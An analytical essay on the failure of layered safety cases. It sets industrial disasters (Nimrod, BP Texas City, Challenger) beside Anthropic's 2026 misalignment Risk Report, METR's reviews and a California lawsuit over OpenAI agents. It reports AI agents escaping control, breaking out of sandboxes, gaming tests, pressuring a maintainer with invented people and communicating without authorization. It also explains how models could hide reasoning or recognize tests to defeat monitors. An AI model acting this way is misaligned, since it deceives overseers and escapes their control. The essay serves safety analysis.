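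A safety case built this way uses its conclusion as a premise. If everyone assumes the aircraft is safe, they treat an unexamined hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a warning. The long flying record was evidence about the fleet as a whole, but it could not show what had kept fuel away from the duct or whether that would continue as the aircraft aged.

The case also seemed to have several layers of scrutiny. The manufacturer did the analysis, the ministry's team managed the work and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the Review, all three failed to do their jobs properly. Three checks by people who share an assumption give little protection if that assumption is false. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage their writers to look for danger rather than reassurance.

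### How Anthropic divides misalignment risk

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a numbered argument that the risk from misaligned models is low. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

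A model with this much access might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. A model might sabotage safety research, either by broadly holding back effort or by targeting particular projects. It might plant flaws in code, or poison training data, to help future misaligned models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

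Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds. Some is known, meaning that the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

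The three results are then added. Multiplying and adding correspond to the two structures of argument. The factors for each kind of misalignment are multiplied, so one very small factor is enough to keep the risk from that kind small. But all three results have to be small, because strong protection against pervasive misalignment doesn't reduce the risk from the context-dependent kind.

| Part of the risk | Anthropic's reasons for thinking it low | How the reasons combine | What could defeat them together |
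|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low (Claim 2), and safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe (Claim 5) | Either could suffice | Models that hide how harmful they are |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3), and safeguards are somewhat likely to stop a catastrophe (Claim 6) | Either could suffice | Models that can deceive both tests and monitors |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4), and safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe (Claim 5) | Either could suffice | The same, or triggers that occur only in real use |
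| Harm outside the eight pathways | The list of threats is good enough (Claim 7) | Must hold as well | A threat that nobody listed |
| Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Risk is low (Claim 8) | Must hold as well | A skilled and motivated insider |

In February, Anthropic rated the corresponding risk "very low but not negligible". In August, it argued that its claims would make the risk from the eight pathways very low, but it rated that risk low because the company had become less certain. As thezvi points out, Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low in Claim 8, so the total risk could not have been rated lower anyway.

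Claim 7 has the same weakness as any coverage table, since safeguards in the listed rows cannot make up for a missing row. Thezvi rejects Claim 7. A company that lists eight dangers and prepares for those eight has learned little about how it would handle a ninth. The misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents in July did not look much like sabotage by a scheming model, since the agents corrupted a training system while trying to get answers to a test. This is a fair objection to the list's completeness, but it does not show that the unlisted risk is large.

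Claim 2 had a different kind of gap. When Anthropic published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of AISI's July test. In that test, Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, which Anthropic described in October as "a severe form of dishonesty". This was far from a catastrophe, and the model was still trying to complete its task, but it meant that Anthropic's catalogue of known misalignment was already out of date when it was published.

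### One claim beneath the others

Claim 1 of Anthropic's Risk Report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them. According to thezvi, the evidence is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason about hard problems without writing the reasoning down, keep things they are thinking about out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only on well-chosen occasions.

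This claim matters so much because many of the others take the form "we looked and found nothing". That is evidence of safety only if a misaligned model would have given itself away. Claim 3, for example, has four supports:

- Anthropic's earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice.
- The training of the current models probably did not produce such misalignment.
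- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model's behaviour, did not find it.

Anthropic rates the conclusions from the second and third supports as only "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong, but it considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely overall. Combining moderate evidence into a strong conclusion is legitimate if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the initial probability that the model is misaligned is 20%, and each of the four observations would be a third as likely if it were. Four independent observations reduce the probability to 0.3%, while three reduce it to 0.9%. But if a misaligned model could hide from all four methods, the observations would be equally likely either way, and the probability would stay at 20%.

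Covert capabilities would also link Claim 3 to Claim 6, which concerns whether safeguards would stop a pervasively misaligned model. Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the assessment misses severe misalignment 1% of the time and later safeguards fail 10% of the time. If it is false, those figures are 50% and 90%. On average, the assessment misses 5.9% of the time and the safeguards fail 18% of the time. Multiplying these averages suggests that both fail about 1.1% of the time, but the correct figure is 4.6%, nearly all of it from cases where Claim 1 is false. Thezvi makes the same objection without numbers, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so the company should not expect to have contained it.

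Anthropic is open about this dependence. According to thezvi, the report acknowledges that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Its section on limitations lists four ways in which the assessment could be mistaken:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make earlier models a poor guide.
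- The models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

The possibility that models recognize tests is a particular problem for Claim 1, because much of the evidence for it comes from tests. A model that could hide its abilities would have a reason to do badly on them, and the results could then be misleading, as they were when the unsafe shutdown program passed every test its blind checker set. Thezvi gets some reassurance from evidence about the models' internal workings, which is the sort of separate support the claim needs because it does not depend on how a model behaves on tests.

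Anthropic's own training may have weakened another support for its safety case, the models' written reasoning. Anthropic discloses in the report that graders saw this reasoning during training more than the company had intended. If models score higher when their reasoning looks good, they may learn to leave out what looks bad, which would make the reasoning less useful both for testing covert abilities and for monitoring. The report also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which questions whether training has taught the models to do well on the assessment itself. That criticism is useful, but a favourable verdict from Claude would have added little, since the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

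Anthropic's argument has an important advantage over the Nimrod's safety case because Anthropic states the assumption everything rests on, which the people responsible for the aircraft never identified in their own case. Anthropic also tests its assumption and says what would follow if it were false. But listing a limitation is useful only if it changes the rating, and thezvi complains that the report concedes several objections and then keeps its conclusions.

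### From repeated attempts to mitigation

Claim 5 includes a chain of reasoning about reversible harm from the company's internal use of its models. It applies to known and context-dependent misalignment, and it has four steps:

1. A model would have to attempt harmful actions many times to cause a catastrophe.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Monitoring would detect at least one of them.
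4. Anthropic would then respond in time to prevent most of the harm.

The argument depends on all four steps, so they are not four layers of defence. If each step independently has a 90% chance of holding, all four hold 66% of the time. That is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, which is only that mitigation is "likely". But at 80% a step, which many people would also call likely, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

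The third step does contain alternatives, because detecting any one attempt is enough. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, Anthropic monitors half of its activity, and monitoring detects a fifth of the attempts it covers. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being monitored, the chance of detecting at least one is 88%. But a model usually does related work in one place. If all 20 attempts fall either in a monitored system or in an unmonitored one, with equal probability, that chance drops to 49%, even though average coverage is the same. Repeated attempts provide less protection when they share a blind spot, as happened with the agents that deleted Anthropic's computing jobs.

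The first step is reasonable for slow sabotage, such as corrupting a research programme over several months, but it does not cover an act that needs to succeed only once. Anthropic (2025) made this distinction in a pilot risk report, which found strong reassurance against harms that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less against "one-off actions". The August report therefore treats irreversible threats separately, arguing that a model that copied itself outside the company, or kept running there in secret, would probably be found and stopped before it did catastrophic damage. Thezvi finds this unconvincing for a model as capable as Model 2, because by then the company would have lost control of the copy.

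A company may also detect a problem and fail to respond. Thezvi notes that Anthropic already finds and tolerates some misalignment in its models, so a dangerous kind might look like the kinds it already tolerates. In May, staff at OpenAI saw unauthorized communication between agents, and no one escalated it. A safety case should therefore define in advance which observations would make the company restrict or withdraw a model. Otherwise, the fourth step depends on people recognizing the importance of something they are used to seeing.

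*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four break-ins by Claude during cybersecurity tests. These are a partial check on the chain, because Anthropic noticed them only in later searches. They do not refute the argument, since the tests were not ordinary internal use and the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. But the models were not trying to hide from Anthropic, so the break-ins should have been easier to detect than the cases the chain is meant to cover.

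Research on control protocols, which are ways to use a model without trusting it, also indicates that combined checks can outperform a single check, but that the combination needs testing against a model that tries to defeat it.

### What METR credited

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning twice this year. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, which might have missed problems because the model could tell that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught.

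METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. This resembles the argument from the Nimrod's flying record and has similar limits, since a few weeks without major incidents are weak evidence about rare triggers or slow sabotage. The difference is that METR treated the record as one of several pieces of evidence and explained how its confidence depended on it.

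The second review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

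Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning much better than its evidence. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic and METR agree on the rating but differ greatly on what supports it. Anthropic presents limited capabilities, alignment, monitoring and response as a combined case, while METR relies mostly on limited capabilities. If METR is right, the case has about one strong layer at present, and that layer gets weaker as models improve. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. The higher score shows that a safety case based on what models cannot do needs frequent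 revision, although it does not show that Model 2 is better at deceiving anyone.

A company can find out how many layers it really has by assuming that each important claim is false, one at a time, and reworking the rating. If dropping the claim about alignment training changes nothing, the rest of the case is enough to support the rating. If dropping Claim 1 turns "low" into "unknown", the report should state that next to the rating, where a reader who needs only the conclusion will see it. The pilot report of 2025 partly did this by stating separately, for each pathway, how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its goals, the company's ability to detect and respond, and other factors.

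To repeat that exercise, outsiders need evidence as well as a well-organized argument. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims are still too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants companies and investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting an evaluator's. Details that would help attackers or competitors have to stay private. But a company could plant harmless imitations of sabotage in its own systems and publish how many ran where monitors could see them, how many the monitors flagged and how many led someone to act. Readers could then see which step in the chain was weakest, and would be unlikely to mistake the three steps for separate defences.

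## Why organizations count one safeguard as another

The finance director refused to limit the payment agent because "access is already locked down". This mistake has at least three possible explanations. The director may not have known that a login check doesn't protect against a deceived agent. The company may have rewarded managers for passing login audits and never asked about deceived agents. Or the director may have understood the danger and decided that it didn't justify three weeks of work. All three look like the same error after the theft, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

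| Explanation | What the records should show beforehand | What should happen when someone points out the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know what a safeguard covers | No mention of the gap, or a sincere claim that the safeguard covers it | They close it if they can |
| The organization rewards having safeguards, not covering failures | Measured safety improves while unmeasured hazards get worse | They agree, and little changes |
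| Managers knowingly accept the risk | Someone with authority weighs the risk against the cost of reducing it | They reply that they already knew |

### The refinery with a good injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the 170-foot tower had reached 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Soon afterwards the liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. The vent system dated from the 1950s, and nobody had connected it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. Vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

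The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that BP had misjudged the danger because its rate of personal injuries was very low. That rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and similar accidents to individual workers. Process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, depends on different safeguards, because the harnesses and seat belts that reduce injuries don't keep a tower from overflowing.

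BP also set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had significantly improved personal safety. BP mistakenly treated this improvement as evidence of process safety, which in a coverage table would mean copying a good score for falls into the row for explosions.

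Even a period without explosions would have been weak evidence that the refinery was well run. Suppose a badly run refinery has a 10% chance of a major explosion each year and a well-run one has a 0.1% chance. The badly run refinery would have a 59% chance of going five years without an explosion, compared with 99.5% for the well-run one. Five years without an explosion would therefore multiply the odds that a refinery is well run by only about 1.7. Texas City's record was much worse, with 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion.

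### What BP's managers knew

Some people at BP clearly misunderstood the hazard. The refinery's formal hazard analysis had not identified an overfilled tower as a possible cause of a liquid release from the vent stack, so nobody gave the tower's level instruments priority for maintenance. Senior executives seem to have sincerely trusted the injury rate. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because that rate had improved. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Its inspectors did not receive BP bonuses, so people can be misled by a poor measure even when they gain nothing from it.

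But BP had received many warnings. After accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, British regulators told the company that injury rates did not reliably measure the risk of a major accident. In late 2004 the head of the Texas City refinery hired consultants, the Telos Group, who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and the refinery's leaders accepted their findings. On March 15, 2005, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever". The two statements fit together better if "safety performance" meant the injury rate.

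BP's incentives help explain why the warnings changed so little. Personal safety figures were the only safety measures in managers' contracts, bonus schemes and plant goals. BP raised the site's bonuses even though three workers had died in 2004. By the end of that year, staff had completed only 33% of the follow-up actions from investigations of process safety incidents. This is what one would expect if managers worked on what the company measured.

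Texas City employees told Telos that injuries counted against managers "on their current watch", while the results of poor maintenance might come on someone else's. The refinery had five managers from 2001 to 2003. If the yearly chance of an explosion is 10%, a manager who stays for one year has a 90% chance of leaving before it happens.

There is also some evidence that BP knowingly accepted the risk. BP ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the head of the refinery objected but won back less than half of it. In February 2005, two senior executives attended a presentation about the refinery's condition, the cuts and the recent deaths. However, the Baker Panel did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money for safety. The executives could also have known that the refinery was in poor condition without knowing that a particular tower could overflow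 near occupied trailers.

Incentives are the best single explanation, because they explain both why people close to the equipment were afraid and why the executives above them were satisfied. They probably combined with ignorance, since a manager whose bonus depends on injury rates has little reason to study explosions. But one accident can't show how common each cause is, because investigators looked for warnings after an explosion, and other refineries may have had similar warnings without a disaster.

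### Checks that miss the gap

Audits can make the confusion worse if they check only whether a safeguard exists. The Baker Panel found that BP's process safety audits mainly verified that the legally required management systems were in place. BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems worked. At Texas City, staff had marked an outdated startup procedure as current and signed off on the location of trailers near the vent stack without a significant hazard analysis. An auditor who counted completed forms would have passed both safeguards and learned less than one who tested the tower's high-level alarm.

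Dividing responsibility creates another gap, because each team can assume that a different team is dealing with the hazard. After merging with the oil company Amoco, BP disbanded Amoco's central process safety group and left most of its work to individual business units. The Baker Panel found no high-ranking leader dedicated to process safety in refining. Headquarters depended on what the refineries reported, and the reports that reached executives and BP's board of directors left out three major accidents at Texas City.

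Organizations may overlook contractors altogether. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or around trailers, the nearest of which stood 121 feet from the vent system. They weren't needed for the startup, and a required safety review would have moved them away, but nobody carried it out. Senior contractors had also told Telos about hazards that they said other plants in the area did not have. BP therefore failed to protect people who might have helped it understand the danger. Anthropic similarly overlooked its contractor platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and its security work that spring left out tests on partners' machines.

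### How departures become normal

The tower had overfilled before, though less severely. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records. Because those startups hadn't ended in disaster, overfilling the tower could easily seem safe.

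The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, a term she developed while studying the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. After a presidential commission's investigation, the accepted explanation was that NASA managers under schedule pressure had knowingly taken a chance and broken safety rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she began with that explanation and abandoned it after more than a year of research. She found that the supposed violations she had chosen to study followed NASA's rules. For instance, commission members thought a manager who "waived" a launch restriction had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed record showing that engineers had completed an extra review and allowed an exception.

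Vaughan found that NASA repeatedly followed the same steps. When a shuttle returned with damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. The next successful flight became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and some of those engineers later opposed the final launch. Vaughan concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

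Vaughan's evidence against the claim that managers secretly broke the rules is strong. But people who follow a procedure for accepting risk still knowingly accept some, even if they misjudge how much. Incentives also mattered. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachute problems because NASA lost expensive boosters when parachutes failed, while damaged seals "didn't have serious economic consequences".

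NASA's four levels of review gave less protection than their number suggested. At the lowest level, engineers presented thick packages of analysis, and arguments could last all day. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and the time to ten minutes. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, explains that the reviewers relied on the booster team for the underlying engineering. They could question the team's presentation, but they were poorly placed to discover a false assumption in the engineering itself.

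The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar drift in the 1990s, in which pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes people towards the limits of safe operation. Defence in depth can hide this drift, because weakening one safeguard usually has no visible effect while the others still work. Suppose a hazard arises ten times a year and three independent safeguards each stop it 90% of the time. Harm occurs about once in 100 years. If one team lets its safeguard slip to 50%, harm occurs about once in 20 years, and that team may never notice the difference. If all three teams do the same, harm occurs more than once a year. This can happen even if every team judges its own safeguard correctly, as long as each assumes that the others are still working.

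Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, sees the same habits in computer security. He draws on a list of causes from health care, including rules that seem stupid and workers who are afraid to speak up.

### Finding out what each safeguard does

If people don't know what a safeguard covers, a coverage table with a named owner for each failure mode should help. At the finance director's company, the row for deceived agents would have had no safeguard and no owner. This remedy is still mostly a proposal, though the missing overfill scenario at Texas City shows why it might help. Each owner also needs the authority to spend money or stop work. The head of the refinery knew about many of its problems but could not get the full budget back.

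A recent effort at Anthropic gives some support for assigning owners. In April 2026 the company stopped changing its training environments (the tasks on which it trains its models) for about a month. It asked the owner of each environment to test and repair it, and required a new certification before a repaired environment returned to use. During this period, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. The process reduced the problem, but some flawed environments still got through later.

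Another remedy is to disable one safeguard in a test environment and see what the others stop. The finance director's company could build a copy of its payment system with fake money, turn off the login check and test whether the daily limit still works. It could then restore the login check, remove the limit and give the agent a fraudulent invoice. The copy must be isolated from the real system so that a failed test does no harm.

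Anthropic normally tries to remove training environments that let a model earn rewards by cheating. To learn what might happen without that safeguard, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that removing bad environments matters, but the researchers had selected environments with known flaws. Ordinary training without the safeguard would probably include fewer of them and might do less damage.

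### Outside review and disclosure

Outsiders can notice problems that insiders have come to accept, but they need the insiders' cooperation to fix them. Telos described many of Texas City's problems two months before the explosion. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently and heard mainly about problems that NASA's engineers considered serious. Reviewers therefore need access to original records and the power to require a response. The Next Web notes that a trust overseeing Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August 2026.

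Reviews after accidents have changed industrial practice. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the Chemical Safety Board has successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the Texas City refinery explosion. According to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*, the industry has improved trailer placement and now tracks safety performance indicators. These changes address known gaps, but the number of completed recommendations doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) also cites its report on a later accident at the Toledo refinery, one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had examined.

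NASA was even less successful at retaining its lessons. It lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and investigators reached findings similar to those about *Challenger*. *Columbia Magazine* reports that a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

Disclosing incidents can help other organizations find gaps they don't know about. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to discover the break-ins by Claude. But disclosure depends on people reporting problems. Texas City's 2005 safety plan listed unreported incidents as a risk and attributed the underreporting to "fear of consequences". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, citing James Reason, recommends protecting people who report errors and reserving punishment for reckless or similarly serious conduct.

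Incentives need to reward process safety directly, for example by making managers' bonuses depend partly on completing equipment inspections on time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends tracking both whether such work happens and how often safeguards fail. A company should also test some of the equipment itself, since managers could otherwise improve their scores by approving careless inspections.

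### Liability and the California lawsuit

Legal liability should work best when managers knowingly accept a risk and expect to pay for the harm. The evidence for this is mixed. In her 1998 review, Vaughan cites two well-known cases, one of price-fixing and one involving the unsafe Ford Pinto, in which executives weighed costs against harm. But an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Another study followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found that prison had not deterred them from offending again. Some surveys of managers found a deterrent effect in certain situations.

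The Texas City explosion shows another limit of fines. OSHA fined BP $21 million, the largest fine it had issued up to then, but this was about 1.4% of the more than $1.5 billion in losses the explosion had already caused. If the prospect of the larger loss did not change managers' decisions, a somewhat larger fine might not have either. The company would pay most of the cost, possibly after the managers responsible had moved on. A court order that makes a company test its safeguards could help even if nobody had understood the risk.

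On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, seeking both money and court orders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and that its culture put growth ahead of safety. These allegations include elements of all three explanations, but the court has yet to decide whether they are true. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company takes misaligned behaviour seriously and has strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit appears to single out OpenAI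 for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The size of any penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers as one violation apiece by each defendant. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

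The suit could encourage or discourage disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Penalties for misleading the public could persuade companies to disclose more, but companies may investigate incidents less thoroughly if they expect prosecutors to use the findings against them. Courts could reduce that danger by punishing concealment more severely than prompt, honest reporting. It is too early to know how the suit will affect AI companies, but a trial could reveal internal records showing what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Vaughan used similar records to challenge the accepted explanation of the *Challenger* disaster.
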